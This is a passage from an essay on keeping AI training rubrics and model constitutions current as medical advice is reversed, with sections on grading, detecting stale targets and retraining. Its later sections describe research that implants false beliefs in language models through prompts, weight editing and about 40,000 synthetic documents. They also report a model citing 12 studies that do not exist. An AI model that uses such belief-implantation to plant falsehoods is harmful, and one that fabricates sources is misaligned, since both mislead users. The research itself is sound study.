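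The threshold depends on the values. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of −1.5, answering confidently is the best choice only when p is above 92 percent, which fits OpenAI's instruction to be more cautious when the stakes are high. But some values that respect the ranking never make hedging the best choice. With 1, 0.1, 0, −0.9 and −1, a model does best to answer confidently when p is above 50 percent and otherwise to say nothing. A developer who trains on the ranking therefore has to choose the values, which matter more than the order.

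### Words instead of percentages

OpenAI wants models to express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" rather than percentages or confidence intervals, unless a user or developer explicitly asks for numbers. This is probably better for most readers, since "73 percent" suggests a measurement that nobody has made. But a reader can't tell whether "I think" means 60 percent or 85 percent, which fall on opposite sides of the 77 percent threshold. After a reversal, a developer also can't calculate from "I think" how overconfident the model was.

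Developers can avoid this problem by asking the model for percentages in testing and letting it use words with ordinary users. They would need to check that the percentages and words match, because agents tested on EvidenceAgentBench often gave an acceptable rating of the evidence and then overstated the finding.

The instruction to express uncertainty is also easy to override. OpenAI classes it as a guideline, the lowest of the spec's five levels of authority, so context alone can override it. If a company asks for short, definite answers in its app, the model might stop hedging without the company intending it. A separate rule against factual errors provides some protection, because under it the model should also hedge when it lacks confidence, and only an explicit instruction can override that rule.

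### The consciousness example

OpenAI comes closest to marking a judgement as provisional in its guidance on whether AI is conscious. A model should not confidently claim either to be conscious or not to be, and if pressed, it should acknowledge that the question is debated. In a commentary note, OpenAI calls this default "a practical choice" because it believes the default reflects "the current scientific consensus", is safer for people who are learning about AI, and is easy for researchers to remove.

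This is a verdict rule whose verdict is that the question is unsettled. A rule that requires doubt can become outdated just like one that requires certainty. If scientists came to agree on an answer, a model following the rule would keep presenting the question as open.

The note would make such a rule easier to revise than most, because an editor could see which reason no longer held and whether the other two were still enough. But it cites no source for the consensus and doesn't describe what finding would change it. It is also commentary for human readers, separate from the model's instructions, so a model trained only on those instructions would learn to express doubt without learning that the doubt depends on the state of the science.

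### Changing the text and changing the model

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Model Spec on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025, and on 18 August 2026. In the August revision, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for older models that didn't reason before answering. OpenAI also publishes the source text in a public repository, where outsiders can compare versions line by line, but the revisions are irregular. If a trial in January 2026 had overturned a judgement in the spec, the correction might not have appeared until August.

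OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and that a broad group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams approves the final version. Most updates come from public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in company policy, and new products or abilities. The list doesn't include new evidence from outside fields. That omission makes sense for a document that is mainly about conduct, but an allergist who found a rule that contradicted a new trial would have to rely on the general feedback process. A constitution that contains more expert verdicts has a greater need for people who follow the relevant fields.

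Revising the text doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, and says that training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach behaviour that the text prohibits, or fail to cover an unusual case. Older models also stay in use after a revision. OpenAI scheduled its o3 model for removal from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, eight days after the August revision, and didn't change developers' access.

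A company can send a correction sooner by adding it to the instructions that a model receives when it runs. This is probably the best first response to a dangerous error, but it is incomplete because models don't always follow revised advice in the prompt.

### Grading old models by new rules

Revising a constitution also changes what a model's score means. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72 percent of the prompts, o3 on 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. Guo and Wolfe expected some of this increase because the spec had changed since the older models were trained, although OpenAI describes the effect as small.

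A large set of reversals might noticeably lower a model's score even if its behaviour is unchanged. Suppose a model follows 80 of 100 rules, including eight of ten that the developer then reverses. If breaking the old version of a rule means satisfying the new one, the model now breaks those eight and satisfies the other two, so its score falls six points, to 74. A model that followed 95 percent of the rules, including the same share of the reversed ones, would fall nine points, to 86, because it had learned the old rules more thoroughly.

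A developer should therefore grade each model against two versions of the text. The grade against the version in force when the model was trained shows how well the training worked, and the grade against the current version shows whether the model is still suitable for use.

Newer models don't always follow a spec more closely. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 920 prompts based on an earlier release of OpenAI's spec. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4o followed the spec more often than the newer GPT-4.1 did. The paper also found that ambiguous wording led the judges to mislabel answers that respected the spirit of a rule. Rules about procedure are especially prone to this problem, because "weigh the evidence" is much harder to apply consistently than "say that the Earth is round".

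Guo and Wolfe reduce the ambiguity by giving the grader a short rubric for each prompt, but a rubric can turn a procedure back into a verdict. To grade how well a model weighed the evidence on peanuts, for example, someone has to write down what a good answer would conclude, and that conclusion can go out of date even while the constitution remains sound. A developer who replaces every verdict in a constitution with a procedure still has to keep the verdicts in the tests up to date.

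### The false-balance objection

Provisional wording can cause harm too. If a constitution describes every judgement as open to revision, a model may present settled questions as if experts were still divided. A parent who asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism might hear that "research continues" and take it as a warning.

Facebook's experience partly supports this objection. Its February 2021 announcement gave four examples of newly banned claims, and in May the company allowed only the one about the virus's origin again. The other three concerned vaccines, including the claims that they cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. If Facebook had softened all four rules because one might prove wrong, it would have weakened three useful ones.

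A model's doubt should match the evidence for the particular claim. OpenAI tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", where there is no valid opposing view. Under the illustrative values, hedging likewise loses 0.29 points when a claim has a 99 percent chance of being right and gains 0.22 points when the chance is 60 percent. A developer can record that a claim is open to revision without having the model mention this to a parent.

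The reply works well for vaccines and smoking, but OpenAI's wording doesn't say what a model should do when expert acceptance and evidence conflict. The two usually agree, though they didn't for the peanut advice in 2001 or for routine stents in 2010. A model that followed acceptance would have given the alternatives hardly any attention, and its developer could have defended this as avoiding false balance. The constitution should state that evidence takes priority in such cases.

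A developer could test whether models can apply this distinction by training two copies of a model, one on a constitution with provisional wording and one without it, and then asking both about settled and unsettled claims. If the provisional wording made the model more doubtful about the harms of smoking as well as about weakly supported advice, the objection would hold for that wording.

For a few claims that researchers have tested well and where an error would be dangerous, a dated verdict is probably safer than relying on the model's judgement each time. Such a rule might read:

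> As of December 2025, tell users that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. This instruction is based on large cohort studies, including one of 657,461 Danish children. Reconsider it if a study of similar size and quality finds a higher rate of autism in vaccinated children. A change in an agency's wording without new data is not a reason to reconsider.

The first sentence would give parents a plain answer. The rest is for the people who maintain the constitution, and the last sentence prevents a new committee from changing the answer just by changing its guidance. Most medical advice is too varied and changes too often to handle this way, so a rule about procedure is the better default.

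## Detecting targets that have gone out of date

A dated rule that lists what evidence would overturn it is useful only if somebody watches for that evidence. One person could do this for a constitution with a few medical claims. HealthBench has about 16,000 accuracy criteria, so a developer who wants to keep a rubric of that size current has to choose which items to check.

Stale targets are training targets that still encode a judgement their field has since abandoned. A model's own knowledge can also be stale, and the two problems are easy to confuse. A model built in 2018 would probably have learned about the LEAP trial. If its developer had graded it against a rubric from 2005, it would have lost points for recommending that infants eat peanut early, and further training would have taught it to stop. A model whose training text ended in 2014 could have lost points on the same question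 under a rubric from 2017, but in that case the rubric would have been right. If the model and the rubric both predate the trial, the model gets full marks and its score doesn't reveal the problem.

A target can also be wrong long before experts change their minds. By 2010, the best evidence contradicted routine stenting for stable angina, but cardiologists had not given it up. A developer who watched only for changes in expert opinion would have kept rewarding the model for recommending it.

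### How quickly advice ages

An item's age is the easiest thing to check. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for the first sign that each one needed updating. A sign could be a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or important new information about harm. Some signs came from comparing a review's wording with the wording of new "pivotal" trials, defined as trials at least three times as large as any earlier one, or published in one of five leading journals.

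The median review lasted 5.5 years before the first sign appeared. If the risk of a sign is the same every year, which statisticians call a constant hazard, then

share still current after t years = 2^(−t/5.5)

which gives 69 percent after three years. The formula also predicts that 22 percent of reviews will show a sign within two years, and the study found 23 percent. Reviews on heart disease aged faster, with 2.7 times the hazard of the others.

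Guidelines seem less likely to go out of date in their first few years than a constant hazard would imply. The median guideline from NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, lasted 60 months. With a constant hazard, 66 percent would still have been current after three years, but about 86 percent were. Revision was still slow. *Updated recommendations* examined nine NICE guidelines and found a median of 7.2 years between versions, so a developer who copied one shortly before its revision may well have got advice that had been out of date for years.

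"Needs updating" is a much weaker finding than "reversed". A review needs updating if a drug turns out to be half as effective as it first seemed, but a model that recommends the drug may still be giving good advice. Spanish researchers searched for newer evidence on a random sample of 113 recommendations from four national guidelines. After about four years, 25 of the recommendations needed updating, but the new evidence changed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. At those rates, about 3,500 of 16,000 criteria would need some edit after four years and about 140 would have reversed. The second estimate is based on a single reversal, so the true number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 800.

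Other counts suggest that reversals are a small share of changes. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which 3 to 9 percent of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. In the test by Vladika and colleagues, 7.5 percent of the questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once involved direct contradictions.

*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive guidelines on 129 topics and found 11 reversals. It counted a reversal only when the new guideline advised against the old practice without replacing it. The old advice often rested on little evidence. One society had relied on two animal studies to recommend antibiotics before endoscopy for patients with recently implanted artificial blood vessels. In another reversal, on heart catheters for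 patients with acute liver failure, neither the old guideline nor the new one cited any studies.

Age can also mislead in the other direction, because advice that nobody tests can last a long time. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 NICE recommendations from the pandemic. Those based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days before an update or withdrawal, while those based only on the committee's consensus lasted 739 days. The difference may partly reflect subject matter, since more than half of the recommendations concerned how to run services. But a recommendation can also last longer because no trials are under way that could overturn it. The advice to avoid peanut lasted eight years without a trial in its favour. An old item that rests on expert opinion is therefore worth checking even if no guideline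 has changed it.

### Watching for new evidence

The developers of a living guideline keep searching for new studies and revise single recommendations as they go, instead of waiting to rewrite the whole document. For its COVID-19 guidelines, NICE searched the literature every week and checked on relevant ongoing trials every month. A new study, the withdrawal of a drug, a change in national policy or a change in the disease itself could trigger an update. NICE published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, so a rubric based on them would have needed review about once a year.

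If each rubric item names the recommendation it came from, a program can alert the developer whenever that recommendation changes. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a similar system for doctors and patients, which uses the living guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology to answer questions and notes when an update has changed the advice. Many alerts would be trivial, though. McFarlane and colleagues classed 791 of 954 updates as major, but that category includes new evidence reviews that didn't change the advice.

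The larger weakness of following guidelines is that they can lag behind the trials. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* examined treatments for critically ill patients that had seemed to save lives in a trial at one hospital. Guidelines had endorsed seven of these treatments based on such trials before larger trials at several hospitals tested them again. The guidelines later dropped two but still suggested the other five, although the larger trials had found no effect on deaths. Some of those five may have other benefits, but a developer who waited for the guidelines to change would have missed the new results.

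The alternative is to monitor the studies directly, and language models are now quite good at the first step, picking out the relevant papers. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 citations from five reviews. It found 96.7 percent of the relevant papers and correctly excluded 97.9 percent of the others. Pairs of graduate-level researchers found 81.7 percent and excluded 98.1 percent. The open models tested in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* did worse. Across 515 prompts, they found 83.6 percent of the relevant papers on average but excluded only 36.6 percent of the irrelevant ones.

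Small differences in the second figure matter a lot because nearly all new papers are irrelevant to any given item. The table applies the reported rates to 10,000 new papers, of which 20 are relevant. The two studies used different papers, so the comparison is rough.

| Screener | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| otto-SR | 19 | 210 |
| Pairs of researchers | 16 | 190 |
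| Open models, average prompt | 17 | 6,327 |

Even with otto-SR, about eleven out of twelve papers that reach the developer are false alarms, but the developer still has far fewer than 10,000 papers to read.

A newly found study may not change a review's conclusions. The fuller abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a further test in which otto-SR updated all 12 reviews in one Cochrane issue. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had used 64. After two people had checked the data, the new studies made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. The other nine reviews had no such change.

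Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, automated more of the process. Their AI agents search for studies, extract the data, rate the evidence and draft a recommendation, and experts step in at set points. The team tested the system on 12 questions from NICE's eye-care guidelines, then removed the experts and the agents that cross-check each other:

| Measure | With experts and cross-checks | Without |
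| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the guideline's studies that the system found | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Share of its selected studies that belonged | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Agreement with NICE on the certainty of the evidence | 86.1% | 68.8% |

Agreement on certainty ratings fell by about 17 percentage points, and a developer would need those ratings to set a model's confidence. Even the full system missed some errors. It called in an expert when two agents extracted different data from a study, but the only errors left in the extracted data were missing numbers, which triggered no alert. Ensembles of reward models similarly miss mistakes that their members share.

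With experts involved, each question took 162 minutes on average, including about 47 minutes of human work. At that rate, checking 16,000 criteria once would take about 12,400 hours of experts' time, or less if many criteria shared a question, as they would. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, reviewed 47 studies published up to 2025 and found none that had validated a complete automated pipeline in a working guideline programme. In one of those studies, language models rated the quality of guidelines 22 to 60 percentage points higher than human appraisers did, depending on the aspect rated, so a developer shouldn't skip an item because of such a rating.

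### Tracing retractions

A retraction can remove the evidence behind an item. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 systematic reviews. When they excluded the retracted trials and repeated the reviews' meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4 percent of the meta-analyses. Evidence from 68 badly distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents.

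Most reviewers could not have avoided using the retracted studies. According to CRESS's *retracted studies impact*, a news item from a French epidemiology centre, 74 percent of the affected reviews in leading medical journals were published before the retraction. Half of the retractions in Xu and colleagues' sample took longer than 21 months. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5 percent of the affected reviews were corrected after the retraction.

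Language models are poor at spotting retractions from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that 82 to 88 percent of them had not been retracted. They made only 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. Instead of relying on a model's memory, developers can use Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers. If each rubric item lists its sources, and each source lists the trials it used, a program can check them all against the database every night.

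### Signals inside the model

A developer can also look for signs of outdated knowledge in the model's internal computations. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,511 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team, who heads a government and who owns a company. The team took the dates on which the answers changed from Wikidata, a public database. For each of six models, they labelled a fact "drifted" if its answer had changed since the model's training cutoff.

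They then trained a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers a model produces as it begins its answer. A high sum predicts drift. The team trained it on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have scored well just by detecting a recent year in the question.

The usual measure for such a test is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen drifted fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models. Methods based on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or internal signs of correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, about the same as guessing. A model that learned a coach's name from thousands of pages still repeats it confidently and consistently after the coach has been replaced.

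Elbadry and colleagues also tested a formula that uses no information from inside the model. It assumes a constant hazard for each fact:

chance of drift = 1 − e^(−ρt)

where ρ is how many times a year the answer changed before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. A post that changed hands four times in 20 years has ρ = 0.2, so its chance of drift after two years is 33 percent. On the facts with at least one earlier change, this formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91.

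In a simulation, the team then checked the 20 percent of questions that each method ranked highest:

| Method of choosing what to check | Share of outdated answers found |
| --- | --- |
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty about its first word | 45% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Random choice (by definition) | 20% |

For a rubric, the probe would be most useful when the model gives the answer that the rubric rewards. If the probe indicates that this answer has probably drifted, the model and the rubric may both rest on the same old advice, which the score would never have revealed.

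But Elbadry and colleagues trained their probe on changes of office-holders and owners, and nobody has shown that it can detect overturned judgements. A head of government often leaves after an election that people discussed for months, so text from before the cutoff may contain hints of the change. The result of a trial is harder to foresee. The probe transferred fairly well to kinds of facts it hadn't seen, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but these were still facts such as who holds a title or runs a company. It did worse on facts that rarely appear with dates in pretraining text, and most medical recommendations are probably like this. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The team leaves medical guidelines to future work, and the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled could supply the labels.

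### When a capable model disagrees with its target

If a strong model keeps losing points on the same item, either the model or the item is wrong. The disagreement is stronger evidence against the item if the model rarely disagrees with sound items.

Suppose a developer has a rubric of 1,000 items, 50 of them out of date, and reviews only the items a model disagrees with. In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the current advice on about 70 percent of the changed recommendations. At that rate, the model would disagree with 35 of the 50 outdated items. If it also disagreed with 10 percent of the 950 sound items, or 95, the developer would find those 35 by reviewing 130 items instead of 1,000. If it disagreed with 30 percent of the sound items, the developer would have to review 320 items, and only 11 percent of them would be out of date.

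When a model and an item disagree, dates can help show which is out of date. It is more likely to be the model if the item is newer than the model's training cutoff, and the item if the model can name a trial that is newer than the item. The developer should also check what the model answers before it sees the target. Zeng and colleagues used two conditions that would suit this purpose. One gave the model an old recommendation with its year but no new evidence, and the other gave it only the clinical topic. If a model gives the newer advice when it sees only the topic but the old advice when the prompt includes it, the model's agreement with the rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is current.

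The test also needs a copy of the model that has not been trained on the rubric. Training on the rubric rewards a model for agreeing with every item, including outdated ones, so a model trained on it will tend to disagree least with the targets it learned best.

A more ambitious use of dissent would be to catch bad advice before the field abandons it. To do that, a model has to predict what studies will find or how experts will respond to them. There is some evidence that models can predict findings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with the real result and one with the result altered. The models picked the real version 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent. But recognising a real result next to a false one is easier than forecasting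 a trial, and few neuroscience papers set out to test an established medical practice.

Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested whether models could anticipate how experts would revise a guideline. In August 2025 they gave two models web search and a 2021 German guideline on a rare group of lymphomas, and asked what needed to change. The committee's revision, which was confidential until its release in October, contained 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's o4-mini-high anticipated 40 percent of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 percent, counting partial matches as half.

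Both models tended to overstate the evidence. They presented drugs as the current standard when only American or Japanese regulators had approved them, and they predicted that new tumour subtypes would determine treatment when the committee used them only for classification. The OpenAI model also cited 12 studies that don't exist. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer should confirm that a study exists before changing a target because of it.

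The experiment scored models against the committee's revision, so it can't show whether a model was ever right when the committee was wrong. A model that had correctly judged the committee too cautious would have lost credit. To test dissent properly, researchers would have to record a model's objections to current advice and compare them with later trial results.

A more modest use of models is to proofread guidelines. Knauer and colleagues used the same two models to audit 28 recently updated guidelines and found clinically relevant errors, such as invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of a cancer's stage. Such errors can end up in a rubric even when expert opinion hasn't changed.

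### Which items to review first

All these signals bear on how likely an item is to be stale. A developer with limited time also needs to know how often the model faces the question and how much harm a wrong answer does. Multiplying the three gives a rough priority:

priority = chance that the item is stale × uses per month × harm per wrong answer

Suppose a developer in 2007 had a rubric with three items. The numbers are illustrative, and harm is scored from 0 to 100.

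| Item | Chance it is stale | Uses per month | Harm | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep peanut from high-risk infants until age three | 0.4 | 3,000 | 20 | 24,000 |
| Call an ambulance for crushing chest pain | 0.001 | 60,000 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Use compression stockings after a stroke | 0.3 | 500 | 5 | 750 |

The peanut advice comes first. The advice on stockings is 300 times as likely to be out of date as the advice on chest pain, but it comes last because few people ask about it and the harm is smaller. A developer who ranked the items only by age or only by weakness of evidence would have checked the stockings advice second.

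The order is sensitive to guesses about rare events. If the chance for chest pain were 0.005 instead of 0.001, its priority would be 30,000 and it would come first. Nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely, so it makes sense to check frequently used, high-stakes items quickly on a fixed schedule and use the formula for the rest. A check can also end without a new answer. In 2007 a reviewer would have found no trial of peanut avoidance. That wouldn't have justified recommending introducing peanut early, but it would have justified rewording the item to reward a model for calling the advice untested.

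### When experts learn from the model

Most of these methods rely on a person to decide whether an item is out of date, and that person may have asked a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then relearn them from what those users write, so that false beliefs can become entrenched. The evidence comes from simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models. In those records, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after new versions came out, and it stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users with different questions. The data also don't show what happens when physicians review medical advice.

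Such a loop could weaken a review considerably. Suppose a physician judging independently would reject a stale item 80 percent of the time. A majority of three such physicians would reject it about 90 percent of the time. Now suppose each physician has an even chance of accepting the answer of a chatbot that learned the old advice from this rubric, and otherwise judges independently. Each would then reject the item only 40 percent of the time, and the majority would reject it about 35 percent of the time. The panel would miss most stale items, and its increased agreement with the rubric would look like evidence that the rubric was still correct.

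A chatbot that has information about the new trial would have the opposite effect, because it could alert physicians who had missed the trial. Consulting a model does harm when the model's errors have the same source as the target's.

Guidelines may soon carry the same risk. Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE in a real update of a guideline on artificial lenses for cataract patients. Reviewers found the result about as acceptable as an update that experts had made without it, so other guideline groups have good reason to adopt such tools. A developer who takes training targets from guidelines made this way would be training partly on a model's reading of the evidence. A second guideline written with the same model would not be an independent check on the first.

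Developers can limit the problem by asking physicians for their judgement before they see any model's answer, and by recording whether each physician consulted a model and which one. Developers should give less weight to approval from physicians who consulted a model if those physicians approve old items much more often than the others do.

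## Retraining on a reversed judgement without losing calibration

Editing an outdated rubric item takes a few minutes, but correcting a model already trained on it is harder because the old judgement is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. A method strong enough to remove the old advice can also change good answers or lower the model's confidence in them.

Suppose that in 2017 a developer wants to update a model to follow the new US guidelines, but the model still tells parents of high-risk infants to withhold peanut until age three. The update should have locality, meaning that it changes the answers that should change and no others. Before choosing a method, the developer has to write down which answers should change and which shouldn't.

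### Four test sets

The recommendation has to change however a parent words the question, and so do conclusions that rested on it, such as a weaning plan that leaves out peanut. But whole nuts can still choke a small child, and a child already allergic to peanut still needs to avoid it. Questions unrelated to peanut should get the same answers as before, with the same confidence.

| Test set | Sample question | Answer wanted after the update |
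| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | "My five-month-old has severe eczema. When can she try peanut?" | New: at four to six months, after an allergy test where needed |
| Consequences | "Write a weaning plan for a baby with an egg allergy." | New: the plan includes peanut, on the same conditions |
| Neighbours | "Can my one-year-old eat whole peanuts?" | Unchanged: no, because of the choking risk |
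| Distant questions | "How long does a broken ankle take to heal?" | Unchanged, with unchanged confidence |

The neighbour set should include a question about a child who came out in hives after eating peanut butter. A model that had only learned "peanut is good for infants" would score perfectly on the recommendation set but endanger that child. The neighbour set should also include a question about what American paediatricians advised in 2001. The answer to that hasn't changed, and a model that can no longer give it can't explain to a grandmother why her doctor told her the opposite of today's advice.

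The model's confidence matters in all four sets. The new peanut advice rests largely on one trial, so the model should present it as probable. If it moves from near-certainty about avoiding peanuts to near-certainty about introducing them early, its answer is better but it is still overconfident.

The distant set has to be much larger than the others because damage to distant answers is more likely to be a small shift spread over many questions. Fifty questions are enough to see whether a recommendation has flipped, but too few to detect a shift like that. If a model gets about 80 percent of questions right, the margin of error is 11 percentage points with 50 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000. Asking the same questions before and after the update also reduces the noise.

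### Supplying the guidance at answer time

The quickest fix is to give the model the revised advice along with the question, instead of changing its weights. The developer stores the 2017 guideline, and a search program retrieves the relevant passage whenever a question seems to concern feeding infants. If the advice changes again, the developer only has to replace the passage. Supplying revised text this way helped the Gemini models more than web search did on changed recommendations.

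However, the old advice is still in the weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a new belief, including putting it in the prompt. The researchers tested 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for a claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B used the claim in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often dropped the claim when the researchers told it to scrutinise what it had learned, or when a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

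A model with the old peanut advice in its weights is right to drop it when a parent argues, but it might drop correct guidance just as readily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make a model hold on to facts given in its prompt by training it on a few hundred documents per fact, with the fact in the prompt each time. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave way when challenged over several turns.

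Since the weights don't change, the model's confidence stays the same on questions where the program adds nothing. The risk to calibration comes from the search. It may miss a parent's question about whether a baby can try satay sauce, and the model then gives the old advice with its old confidence. The program will also sometimes insert the peanut passage where it doesn't belong. The developer should therefore run all four test sets on the complete system, letting the search program decide what to insert, rather than only pasting the right passage into each question.

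### Editing the weights

In 2022 researchers introduced two methods, ROME and MEMIT, that find where a model stores a particular fact and change only the weights there. ROME edits a single layer of the network, while MEMIT spreads its changes over several. Both treat a layer as a lookup table. The layer takes in a list of numbers k, called a key, which represents the subject of the question. It multiplies k by its weights W to produce another list, which steers the answer. The editor works out which list v would produce the new answer and then changes the weights so that k leads to v. In its simplest form, the smallest change that does this is

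Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀ / (k · k)

where k · k is the key multiplied by itself, entry by entry, and summed. The same change also affects every other question whose key resembles k. For another key k′, the layer's output moves by

Δk′ = (v − Wk) · (k · k′) / (k · k)

so the overlap between the two keys determines how much of the edit leaks. Suppose the key for a question about a child with a peanut allergy has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, and the key for a weaning plan has an overlap of 0.2. The edit then pushes the answer about the allergic child three times as hard as it pushes the weaning plan, although only the plan should change. The formula takes account of how similar the questions look to the network, which may have little to do with whether one answer follows from another.

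Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the result on a test called RippleEdits. If an edit moves a footballer to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the player's nationality should not. They tried five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters:

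| Method | Related facts that updated correctly | Facts that should have stayed but changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

These columns correspond to the consequence and neighbour sets, and the methods did badly on both. AlphaEdit is designed to have no effect on a stored sample of keys that the developer wants to protect, but it doesn't protect keys outside the sample.

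The team's own method plans changes to a fact and its related facts together, limits spillover to other facts, and skips the edits it rates as riskiest, about 4 percent of them. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 58 to 73 percent on three measures of how well related facts update, compared with 49 to 69 percent for the best earlier results. On two measures of how well other facts survive, it scored 72 and 64 percent, up from 59 and 50. Slightly fewer of the requested edits took hold, 96 percent compared with 99 percent for the best alternative. The method is a real improvement, but it still disturbs more than a quarter of the facts it should leave alone, so it isn't ready for advice about allergic children.

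Medical advice is also a poor fit for these tools, which require each fact to have a subject, a relation and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each of their claims into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, and the edited model often learned one aspect of a claim without connecting it to the rest. A model edited with the peanut guidelines might learn "four to six months" but not the allergy test.

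Editing can damage calibration in two ways. In *CaseEdit* (2025), a model's confidence in an edited fact fell as the researchers made more edits after it, though the new answer generally remained its top answer. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) reports a more worrying effect, in which repeated edits made a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary accuracy test after each edit would not have detected this. The paper's main measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve, rises as that separation gets worse. It grew by 0.107 after repeated edits and by 0.005 in a matched control. A second family of models showed the same pattern.

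Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, address part of this problem with a method called SoftEdit. It pushes the model towards a distribution, such as 80 percent for one answer and 20 percent for another, rather than towards a single answer as other editing methods do. The edit can therefore set the model's confidence. They take the distribution from the spread of users' answers, which would have been the wrong source in the peanut case, but a developer could instead base it on the strength of the evidence.

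### Training on synthetic documents

A model learned the old advice by reading about it many times, so one way to replace it is to have the model read about the new advice many times. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. A language model turned the description into about 40,000 documents, among them news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then criticised and revised them.
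3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

The web pages and the marker at the start of each synthetic document are meant to preserve locality. Without them, the model brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The long description helps with consequences, which a bare claim leaves open. For example, the claim that bakers use hotter ovens doesn't settle whether cakes take less time. For peanuts, the description should state explicitly that the choking advice still holds.

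This method produced much firmer beliefs than prompting or AlphaEdit did. The trained models applied the claims in tasks only loosely related to them and usually kept them through the four-turn argument. Up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference to their beliefs. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still pick it out as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. The advice to feed peanut early contradicts older advice but no basic law of nature, so it should be one of the easier cases.

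This firmness has drawbacks when the judgement is provisional. Slocum and colleagues count it as success when a model resists every counterargument, but a developer who expects guidelines to change again wants a model that resists unsupported objections and changes its answer when shown a good trial. Training on forty thousand documents asserting the same thing will probably also make the model more certain than one trial justifies. The documents could instead describe the trial, grade the evidence and mention what would change the advice. That seems worth trying, but the experiments with implanted beliefs didn't test it.

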